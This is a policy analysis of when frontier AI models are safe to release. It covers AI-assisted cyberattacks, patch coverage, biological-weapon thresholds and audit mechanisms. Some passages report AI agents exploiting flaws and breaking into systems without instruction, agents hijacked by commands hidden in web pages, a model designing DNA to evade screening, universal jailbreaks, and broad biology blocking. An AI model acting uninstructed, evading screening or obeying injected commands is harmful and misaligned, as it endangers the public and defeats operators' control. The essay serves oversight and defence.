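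In the Cisco case, CNews' *Опасная уязвимость в Cisco активно эксплуатируется* (2026) reports that the Russian security company F6 found comments and descriptions of fixes typical of an AI assistant in the attackers' Python scripts. The attackers used those scripts after breaking in, to scan the internal network and look for passwords. This is good evidence that AI helped with the later stages, but it doesn't prove that the break-in depended on it. CISA separately confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw, which Cisco had patched in late October.

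The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) describes AI agents exploiting a flaw before a fix existed. This doesn't by itself establish that a criminal was directing them. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test, without an attacker directing them.

Researchers at the security company Claroty showed that AI could help build exploits for the French refrigerator systems in 28 minutes for about $6. That makes the speculation plausible but doesn't show what happened.

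It is hard to learn much about release policy from these cases without knowing which model the attacker used. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would be evidence against its safeguards, while an attack using GLM-5.3 would be evidence about open weights. An attack using an older public model would show that restricting Mythos made little difference in that case. Developers are best placed to identify the model because they can search their own logs for the activity, but they can't do this for open models running elsewhere.

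### Whether exploitation has risen

The Center for AI Safety cites Google research that attributes this year's doubling in the monthly rate of disclosed vulnerabilities to AI. But more disclosures don't imply an equal rise in successful attacks, as The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out. Many of the extra reports come from defenders.

Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws after their disclosure. Hacktron reports that confirmed break-ins were much rarer, and that the security company Wiz had seen no complete, successful exploit in its own data. The exploit depends on how each server arranges its memory, so an exploit that works on one server usually fails on the next. Attackers' need to adapt the exploit to each server protected many sites, but frontier models could do that kind of work in hours.

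The PHP case also supports the worry that attackers can learn of a flaw while it is still secret. Several researchers, all using AI, had developed the exploit in the months before the public disclosure, and Amazon recorded an attempt to use it on a decoy system four days before that disclosure. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details. They may have leaked, or the attacker may have found the flaw independently, as several researchers had.

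By December, US agencies were treating AI-assisted attacks as a growing problem. *Cyber Security Headlines, Official Warnings and Threat Levels* lists Cybersecurity Dive reports on a new FBI programme to respond to a "surge in AI-enabled attacks" and on CISA's advice for resisting attacks by AI agents. Investigators are presumably seeing more cases, though some of the increase could come from their looking harder for signs of AI than they did a year ago.

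The less alarming counts from Mosk and VulnCheck cover only Glasswing firms and flaws traced to Anthropic, so they don't rule out a rise elsewhere. Attempts and AI-assisted campaigns have probably increased, but the size of any increase in successful attacks is still unknown.

### "No surge was seen, so release was safe"

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert wrote that releasing Mythos's weights in April would have been more or less fine. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. By the end of October, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by this argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment.

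A month is too short to judge how much attackers have used a new model. They need time to build it into their tools, and victims may not notice a break-in until long after it happens. Attackers tampered with the update servers of the backup program AOMEI Backupper between April and July, for example, but the case only became public in October. Nobody has shown that AI was involved. If attacks with GLM-5.3 take as long to become public, a review in early October would have missed almost all of them.

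It is also hard to draw conclusions about Mythos from GLM-5.3, because by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had spent months fixing what Mythos Preview found, whereas in April they had barely started. A quiet September could therefore be a result of that head start, so it is poor evidence that the head start was unnecessary.

Public evidence doesn't support blaming October's attacks on open-weight models. The open models that Hacktron tested couldn't adapt the PHP exploit, and nobody has publicly tied the main campaigns to GLM-5.3. Lambert is right that what has happened so far is less disastrous than some people predicted. He also notes that an attacker using Epoch's Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

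### "Others will release anyway, so waiting is pointless"

This argument is right that a restriction stops helping once attackers have an equally good substitute, but it leaves out the lasting benefit of the delay. At their pace from May to November, open-source maintainers could fix about 600 of the flaws Anthropic reported during a six-month delay, and once users install those fixes, they help against every later model.

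Each added month of delay brings less benefit than the one before. Suppose a substitute takes six months to appear on average and, if it hasn't already appeared, is equally likely to do so in any month. A three-month delay would then give defenders an average of 2.4 months before attackers had either model. Extending the delay from nine months to twelve would add only about half a month, because a substitute would probably have appeared by then. In both cases, excluded defenders would go without the model for the full three months.

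When rivals release their models also depends partly on a developer's decision to release its own. Competitors can copy answers from a model on general release, and a rival's poorly safeguarded release can trigger the clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements. If every developer assumes that the others will release first, their models can come out sooner than they otherwise would have.

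## Biological capabilities, where no software patch exists

Delaying a model's release helps defenders much less when the danger is assistance with biological or chemical weapons. People's bodies can't be patched like software, and existing defences take months or years to build and depend mostly on governments.

### What takes the place of a patch

| Defence | How quickly it can work | Coverage |
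|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Before a weapon exists, if the supplier notices the order | Largely voluntary; the main industry group puts its members, who screen, at about 80% of commercial capacity |
| Disease surveillance | Days to weeks after people fall ill | Fairly good for familiar diseases in rich countries, thin elsewhere and for unknown pathogens |
| Vaccines and treatments | At once if stockpiled; about 11 months for the first Covid-19 vaccines | Stockpiles for a few known threats, such as smallpox |
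| Protective equipment | At once if people already have it, months if factories must expand | Enough masks for a small part of most populations |

Screening is the only one of these that can stop someone from building a weapon, because anyone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. But it misses some dangerous orders. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised orders the team placed for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus.

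AI models could weaken screening further. In its September system card, Anthropic reports a test of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could design DNA fragments that pass screening and still assemble into a working virus. The model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. It did well on the criteria for passing screening and worse on those for proper assembly. Anthropic doubts that the scores are very informative about real viruses and plans to drop the test.

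Vaccines are the closest thing to a patch, and they have the same problem with coverage. A year after regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time to a new vaccine to 100 days. That would be much faster than now, but still slow compared with an outbreak. If ten people are infected and the total doubles every week, about 200,000 are infected by day 100. If masks and distancing stretch the doubling time to two weeks, the total is about 1,400. This example is only illustrative, but it suggests that equipment people already have may matter more than a somewhat faster vaccine. In March 2020, however, the US stockpile held only about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

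Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so casualties don't multiply as they can in an epidemic. But victims may need treatment within minutes, so the main defence is controlling the ingredients.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's policy has one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones:

| Threshold | Who the model would help | What it would let them do |
|---|---|---|
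| CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon, and use it, with potentially catastrophic damage |
| CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop a new weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit |

Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether a model has reached CB-1, so it treats its recent models as if they had. The test scores support that caution. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts.

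CB-2 is a closer call. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Reviewers found errors of scale and dose figures that were really guesses, and the model kept returning to the same design. People who didn't know how to challenge it tended to carry its mistakes forward.

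Another exercise in the same system card is less reassuring. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists. Graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists weren't necessarily world-leading and the task was defensive, so the result doesn't show that the model has reached CB-2. But it does show the model making up for missing expertise, which is what CB-2 is about.

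The November results for Mythos 5.2 went further in the same direction. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) in which 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed that conclusion, which Anthropic hasn't specified. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company also updated the CB-2 threshold during the year, so conclusions from different dates may not be comparable.

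*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the September model probably fell short. It criticises the verdict for depending on too few people, since the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability, because the human participants it was compared with had perhaps two to ten times the resources. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a version to assess for other dangers. That objection seems fair, given that Anthropic itself holds its judgement "with some uncertainty".

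Anthropic judged Mythos 5 and 5.1 to be below CB-2 but still restricted research biology on both, so the judgment made little difference to the release.

OpenAI was similarly cautious. Its High level in biology is close to CB-1, because it covers meaningful help for novices in making known threats. OpenAI first applied the level to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. It applied the level to GPT-5 a month later. It then added safeguards and kept the products on general release. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* describes an exception for selected institutions, which can get more detailed answers after OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security and intended use.

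### The trial with novices

Most of these tests measure what a model writes or what experts think of it, but Hong and co-authors (February 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people in the group with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

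The group with models did better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and co-authors estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from models reducing the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the core sequence. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with the usual 80% power would take roughly 320 people in each group.

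The trial is still good evidence that a model with high scores on virology questions doesn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers. About 95% of the people with a model failed to complete the sequence. This was a reason to think that mid-2025 models were less dangerous than their benchmark scores suggested.

The trial of novices can't settle the matter for Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, which are more than a year newer and may be better at noticing what a novice has done wrong. The need for laboratory skill may also shrink. In August, Anthropic previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment directly, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of life sciences told Reuters that automating laboratory work was still in its "very early innings".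 This is therefore more of a concern for later models. A trial of novices is also evidence about CB-1 only, because it doesn't measure how much a model helps a trained team design something new.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Even a prompt repeat of the trial by Hong and co-authors would have trouble keeping up with new models. They ran theirs in the summer of 2025 and published it about six months later, and Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026.

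### Blocking biology, then letting some of it back

Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Anthropic as trying in 2025 to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company instead chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because a classifier precise enough to separate safe questions from dangerous ones would have delayed general release by weeks or months.

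Separating legitimate biological work from harmful work is hard because legitimate work often starts with something dangerous. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started with the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. Blocks fell by 85%. Anthropic later described this figure as covering elementary biology and medical questions, so the reduction mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5. Biology blocks fell by about another 40% with Fable 5.2 in November, but Help Net Security reports that the model still blocks most biology research.

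Researchers who need more have to apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It gives vetted professionals a Mythos model with looser biology safeguards but all other safeguards in place. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by late August, when Mythos 5.1 was about to launch for US organisations only. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the programme as recently expanded and invited organisations doing biomedical research to apply.

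Biologists had good reason to complain about the months in between. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. The restriction looked especially awkward in late August, when Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* promoted a discounted plan for scientists but added that those working in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models.

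Anthropic answered that it had known the blocks would frustrate legitimate users, and had accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. It promised to give those users access through vetting. OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a few months, but it gets weaker the longer a vaccine researcher in an excluded country has to wait.

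Anthropic also has a commercial interest in who gets access. It has bought a biotechnology company, Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million, and set up its own laboratory. A drug company that applies for access to Mythos may therefore be applying to a future competitor. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has refused anyone for that reason, but an outside body to hear appeals would be as useful here as in cybersecurity.

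Vetting also has to deal with people who hide who they are. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had closed several accounts over work that looked close to bioweapons research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes one user who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can be legitimate, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the researchers meant harm. It acted because they had also disguised their location and the purpose of their work. The Korea Times reported some scepticism about the disclosure, which doesn't prove that a weapons programme existed.

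### What parity could mean here

Defenders in cybersecurity can in principle match attackers' speed, but defenders in biology can't if they wait for an attack, because even a vaccine ready in 100 days arrives after the pathogen has spread. Counting successful biological attacks before and after a model's release is also a poor way to judge its safety. Such attacks are so rare that a year without one would be very weak evidence that the release was safe, and a single failure could kill a great many people.

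A parity condition would therefore have to depend on defences already in place. It might require that every DNA supplier screens its orders, that surveillance can detect an unfamiliar pathogen within a couple of weeks, and that respirators are stockpiled for essential workers. Governments should do all of this anyway. But making it a condition for releasing a model would be close to a permanent ban, since it would take years and no AI company can make it happen.

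Giving defenders the model first also helps less than it does with software. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that bind tightly to chosen targets, including one on the Nipah virus. Anthropic reports that its best designs for the Nipah target bound about ten times as tightly as the best competition entries. Such a protein could be the start of a treatment, but somebody still has to test it in animals and people, manufacture it and distribute it. A head start of a few months covers only a small part of that work.

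Safeguards must therefore provide most of the protection. If a cyber safeguard fails, a patch may still protect the target, but if a biology safeguard fails, the remaining obstacles are laboratory skill, materials and a screening system that has let disguised orders through. Developers therefore have good reason to tolerate more false alarms in biology, and to treat a universal jailbreak, one that works across many biology questions, as an emergency even if nobody has misused it. Time reported in 2025 that Anthropic had already learned of one universal jailbreak through its bounty programme and fixed it.

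The safeguards also have to cover more than the newest model. On one test of designing binding proteins, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, higher than Mythos 5.1 at 79.1%. The scores suggest that restricting only the Mythos models would leave similar abilities available elsewhere, although protein design isn't weapons design. If a developer published the weights of a model at CB-1, users could remove its safeguards, and the developer would be relying almost entirely on defences that it doesn't control and that mostly aren't ready.

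## How a release threshold could be set and verified

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a threshold that outsiders could use to tell whether a model is ready for general release. To write one, someone has to turn each condition for release into a statement that others could check and might find false. In biology, only the statements about safeguards, the model's conduct and outside evaluation would be of much use.

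### Indicators that outsiders could check

| Condition | Candidate indicator | Data source | Possible auditor | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Share of the serious flaws on a fixed list that have a tested patch, and share of affected systems that have installed it | Maintainers' releases, update servers, network scans | A vulnerability clearinghouse | Confirm fewer flaws, or rate them as less severe |
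| Parity | Time until 90% of machines in the slowest sector have a patch, compared with the time a similar model needs to build an exploit | Patch records and timed exploit tests | A government institute such as AISI | Measure software that updates itself |
| Safeguards | How often attackers with a fixed budget complete tasks that weaker models can't do | Full records of attempts, including failures | Testers the developer didn't choose | Train against the test, or keep the budget small |
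| Conduct | Serious uninstructed actions per 1,000 long tasks | Complete logs of what agents did | An evaluator with access to the logs | Run easier tasks, or classify the actions as instructed |
| Outside evaluation | Share of the other four results that an outsider has reproduced on the released version | Published reports | A standards body | Admit friendly testers, or change the model after the test |

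US agencies have supplied a usable definition for conduct. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance of 16 October from the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agency CISA. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker directed it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads, so hijackings of this kind are not control incidents. This suits studies of whether a model departs from its instructions by itself. A release rule would need to count hijacked agents under safeguards, or a developer could leave them out of both the conduct and safeguard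 totals.

Patch installation is the hardest thing to measure. Civilian federal agencies may be the easiest place to start, because CISA can give them orders. CISA's directive of 10 June changes how agencies decide what to fix first, and Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls it the clearest enforceable measure to follow that month's executive order on AI. An auditor could check the agencies' records against scans of their networks. The results would be of little use for judging hospitals, though, since CISA can't order a private hospital to install anything.

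### An illustrative threshold, applied to Glasswing

Suppose a developer could put a model on general release once maintainers had patched 90% of the confirmed high-severity flaws it found, and users had installed the patches on 80% of affected systems. These numbers are only an illustration. The latest Glasswing figures, from 2 November, give the following results:

| Part of the rule | Figure | Result |
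|---|---|---|
| 90% patched, counting every flaw Anthropic reported | 629 of 5,087 (12%) | Fails |
| 90% patched, counting public ledger entries except duplicates and withdrawals | 217 of 5,276 (4%) | Fails |
| 90% patched, best case for serious flaws | 629 of 1,094 (57%) | Fails |
| 80% of systems updated | None available | Unknown |

The ledger figure comes from VulnCheck, which counted 7,349 public entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that were withdrawn. Neither that figure nor the 12% is a good test of the rule, because both include minor flaws.

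The third row is a best case because the November totals mix all severities. By May, reviewers had already confirmed 1,094 flaws as high or critical. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws in that group, maintainers would still be 356 patches short of 90%. At the recent pace of just over three a day, they would reach 90% in late February 2027. Fixes that Anthropic hasn't noticed would make that date earlier, but serious flaws confirmed since May would make it later, probably by much more.

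The result also covers only part of the project. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source findings. When partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix their own products, the fixes never appear in Anthropic's ledger, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether they passed, though they may well have.

The second half of the rule has no result, and a release rule has to state in advance how to treat missing data. If missing data counted as a pass, developers would have an incentive not to collect any. Counting it as a failure is safer, but it would block release until somebody paid to measure installation.

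Meeting both halves of the rule would close 72% of the exposure (0.9 × 0.8). The 80% is also an average across all affected systems. If 90% of those systems are in offices that have updated 86% of them, and the other 10% are in hospitals that have updated 26%, the rule is met while most of the hospital systems are still vulnerable.

### Why a fixed percentage discourages searching

Between early September and early November, the number of fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger rose from 202 to 217, while its total findings rose from the 26,153 that Garrity recorded to 37,966. The fixed share therefore fell from 0.77% to 0.57%, although software had become slightly safer. If Anthropic had stopped looking for flaws in September, the share would have risen to 0.83%.

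A rule that counts only confirmed flaws also gives a developer in a hurry an incentive to leave candidate flaws unchecked, because each one a reviewer confirms makes the 90% threshold harder to reach. In May, Anthropic had about 4,450 unchecked candidates rated high or critical. There is no evidence that it has deliberately left them unchecked, and its reviewers have plenty of other reasons to be behind.

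Freezing the list on a set date removes part of the incentive, because later discoveries no longer count against the developer. The developer still benefits from searching less thoroughly before that date. An auditor can detect this by searching the same code independently and comparing the two lists. Suppose the developer found 60 serious flaws, the auditor found 50, and 30 were on both lists. The developer found 30 of the auditor's 50, or 60%, so it probably found about 60% of all the flaws, which suggests a total of around 100. If maintainers had patched 54 of the developer's 60, the developer would report that 90% were patched, but the true figure would be closer to 54%.

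This estimate assumes the two searches are independent. Two copies of the same model tend to find the same flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The auditor should therefore use a different model or human specialists for the second search, and treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Dates, milestones and estimates of risk

A date is the easiest rule to verify, and a developer can't meet it sooner by counting differently, but it can pass with hardly anyone protected. The executive order of 2 June sets a limit of this kind by offering the government up to 30 days with a model. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), an earlier draft had 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change because laboratories could comply "without delaying new model releases". If the 30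 days don't delay a release, they may still be long enough to test the model, but they give defenders no extra time to patch. They also come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, so most defenders don't have it yet.

Commey prefers to define a head start by milestones rather than a date. He lists tested patches, protected assets, coverage of open-source dependencies, and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise deploy a fix. These milestones are much closer to what people care about, but one overloaded maintainer, or one hospital with an obsolete scanner, can delay everyone else.

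A risk rule would permit release when the expected harm from releasing is lower than the expected harm from waiting. In principle this is the right comparison, because it takes rival models, safeguards and defenders who lack access into account together, but it is also the easiest rule to manipulate. Commey's ranking of policies changed with the ranges he chose for his inputs, and a company that wants to release could choose ranges that favor release without writing anything false.

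A workable compromise is a milestone with a review date. For example, a developer might promise to release once the critical flaws on a frozen list have patches in the 200 most widely used projects, and to review the decision after 24 weeks regardless. If the milestone hasn't been met by then, the developer has to publish its reasons for waiting longer. The developer then relies on its risk estimate only in the hard cases, and other people can see the assumptions behind it.

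### What a release review would contain

Commey sets out a checklist for the memorandum that should accompany a release decision. The reviewer should:

1. State the period the decision covers.
2. List the groups it affects.
3. Give each group's chance of having the capability under restriction and under release.
4. Give the evidence for how well each group turns access into harm or protection.
5. Define what would reopen the decision.

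His illustrative baseline rates can fill in the third item. Over six months of restriction, about 38% of sophisticated attackers and 30% of excluded defenders would find a substitute. An immediate release would raise both figures to 100%, an increase of 62 percentage points for the attackers and 70 for the defenders. The figure for opportunistic attackers would rise from almost zero to 100%. This is the largest increase, and these are the attackers whom safeguards are most likely to deter, so under these rates the memorandum should concentrate on how well the safeguards work against unskilled people. Real rates could justify a different focus.

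No single organisation holds all the evidence. Commey proposes that the laboratory report on the alternatives available to attackers, the people who would become able to attack if the model were released, and the legitimate work that the model's safeguards block. Cloud companies know how often banned users return under new accounts and how often a service refuses people who are responding to a real attack. Maintainers and security firms know how long they take to produce a validated patch once they have access to the model. A review written only by the laboratory would therefore be weakest on whether anyone has been protected.

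He lists four events that should trigger a new review: newly published foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and failure to deploy promised protections. The release of Kimi K3's weights in July would have reopened the April decision on Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 would have reopened it again. New open models appear so often that reviewers would never finish unless the first trigger required a minimum capability, such as completing a task that only the restricted model could do before.

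### How a safety case would connect the evidence

A checklist doesn't show how strong safeguards could make up for poor patching. A safety case can, because its author has to connect each piece of evidence to a claim and each claim to the conclusion. For a cyber release, the conclusion might be that general release will add no more than a stated number of serious intrusions over six months. These claims could support it:

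- Few attackers can get dangerous help from the model.
- The developer stops most of those who do before they finish an attack.
- Most of the systems they would attack have the relevant patches.
- The model rarely attacks anything without instructions.

Suppose 1,000 people seriously try to misuse the model, 2% get past the safeguards, monitoring stops three-quarters of those, and 72% of their targets are already protected. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.28, or 1.4. Attacks that the model starts by itself would add to that number, since better patching doesn't change how often they happen.

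The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. If someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, all 1,000 get past the safeguards and the expected number rises to 70. If the same jailbreak also hides the activity from monitoring, the number rises to 280. A reviewer should therefore spend more time looking for a single cause that could defeat several layers than checking whether the first figure is 2% or 3%.

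A company should also state what result would refute each claim in its safety case. It could replace "monitoring stops most attackers", which is hard to challenge, with "monitoring will stop at least 15 of 20 hired attackers within six hours", which a witnessed test could refute. Without such tests, a safety case can become a justification for a release the company has already decided on. Google DeepMind reviews its own safety cases, so giving an outside reviewer the authority to reject one would be a large change.

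### Who can check or stop a release now

| Mechanism | Status for developers | What it allows | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary | Up to 30 days of early government access | Framework finished in August but still unpublished in mid-October |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Voluntary | Collecting and checking flaws, and coordinating patches | Launched in July as Gold Eagle |
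| CAISI's pre-release tests | Voluntary | Testing a model, but not blocking it | Renamed, without a permanent head |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies police themselves | No announced plan for monitoring |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Outsiders check a company's practices from inside | Companies can limit or end access |
| US export controls | Binding | Cutting off foreign users | Applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, then lifted |
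| EU AI Act | Binding | Evaluation, restriction or withdrawal in the EU | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Fines for not publishing or following a safety framework | In force since January |

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of cyber ability. A developer can then choose to give the government early access and help it pick trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. It also sets no test result at which a developer must withhold a model from the public, so the classified threshold determines only which models the government asks to see.

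Outsiders can't check even that much. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified and that the White House had still not released the framework, which is unclassified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the framework, while much of the industry didn't know which models it covered. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unreleased on 10 September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That is stronger than the order's wording, but a company that remembers the June export order may not feel free to refuse.

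Keeping the test questions secret, even if justified, is no reason for the same agency to write the standard and decide who has met it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, which would help a utility understand why it was refused.

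The clearinghouse is the most promising source of patch data. Under the order, it coordinates the search for flaws, validates them and prioritizes fixes. Anthropic has promised to take part. If several developers submitted their findings, the clearinghouse could hold the frozen list, and no developer could shorten it. However, Commey notes that the July announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone was fixing the flaws.

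CAISI is in a weaker position than it was in the spring. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more money, but they make its verdict on a politically important release harder to trust.

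The same report covers the September accord, in which Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". It also covers the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting, who could see logs that no other outsider gets. But a company could suppress unfavorable findings by dismissing its evaluator, so the contract should let the evaluator publish a notice if its access ends.

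Among the binding mechanisms, only the EU's fits a release threshold well. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model and, where necessary, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover the EU market and apply mainly after a model is available, so they suit withdrawal better than approval. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, but it does not require an independent audit. If a framework sets no pass marks, the state has little to enforce.

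US law may change in 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a reworked FRONTIER Act that would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. Its new audit duties would cover AI systems that help build their successors, which is a different danger from public access to exploits. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so any of these changes would probably require Trump's agreement or many Republican votes.

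### Dependence on developers, secrecy and delay

An auditor can look for false entries in a developer's records by checking a random sample. If the auditor picks 60 of the 629 claimed patches and all of them are genuine, the share of false claims is probably below 5%. Sampling the list can't reveal flaws the developer left off it, so the auditor also needs to run an independent search. To assess an agent's conduct, the evaluator needs complete logs rather than summaries, and should choose which logs to read. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of agents, told the Associated Press that a test of whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

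The need for secrecy is a stronger objection when it concerns details of an unpatched flaw, though even there secrecy is becoming less useful. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit before the official disclosure. If he is right, an embargo protects users for less time than maintainers assume, and projects should shorten the gap between writing a fix and shipping it. A sealed audit would protect the details in any case. A developer has much less reason to keep the pass mark secret, since an attacker learns nothing useful from a threshold such as "90% of serious flaws".

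Delay does harm, partly to defenders who are waiting for the model. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that independent assessors would add time and expense. Assessors can do much of their work while the developer runs its own tests, as Sacks suggested for the government's 30 days. But people can't patch flaws during that time if they don't yet know about them. A threshold should therefore have separate deadlines for the audit and for the defenders' head start, so that a slow audit doesn't add months to a restriction that defenders no longer need.

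### Monitoring and withdrawal as part of the threshold

Several of the estimates behind a release can only be tested after it. The developer should therefore write its conditions for withdrawal before the release, together with what it would take to restore access:

| What monitoring finds | Response | What would restore normal service |
|---|---|---|
| Promised patches are late | Postpone the next group of users | The missing patches ship |
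| Misuse attempts rise sharply, with no known success | Pause new accounts and tighten classifiers | The rate returns to its earlier range |
| A jailbreak unlocks something weaker models can't do | Send all cyber requests to a weaker model | Outside testers fail with the method and with variations on it |
| Someone uses the model in a serious attack, or it attacks an outside system uninstructed | Suspend the model | The developer finds the cause, and an outsider tests the fix |

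The responses differ because alarms are often wrong. If a trigger misfires in 2% of weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 65%. That risk is tolerable when the response is to pause new accounts, but not when it takes a coding tool away from millions of people. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 completely. Sending only the cyber requests elsewhere would have let most users keep using the model, but it wouldn't have satisfied an order that covered every foreign national.

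A withdrawal rule also has to provide for defenders who are already responding to an attack. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified responders, limited to one case. They would work in an isolated workspace with tamper-evident logs, and their use would be reviewed afterwards. Alternatively, he suggests that responders could use a vetted model they already keep on their own machines. A hospital would have to arrange either option in advance.

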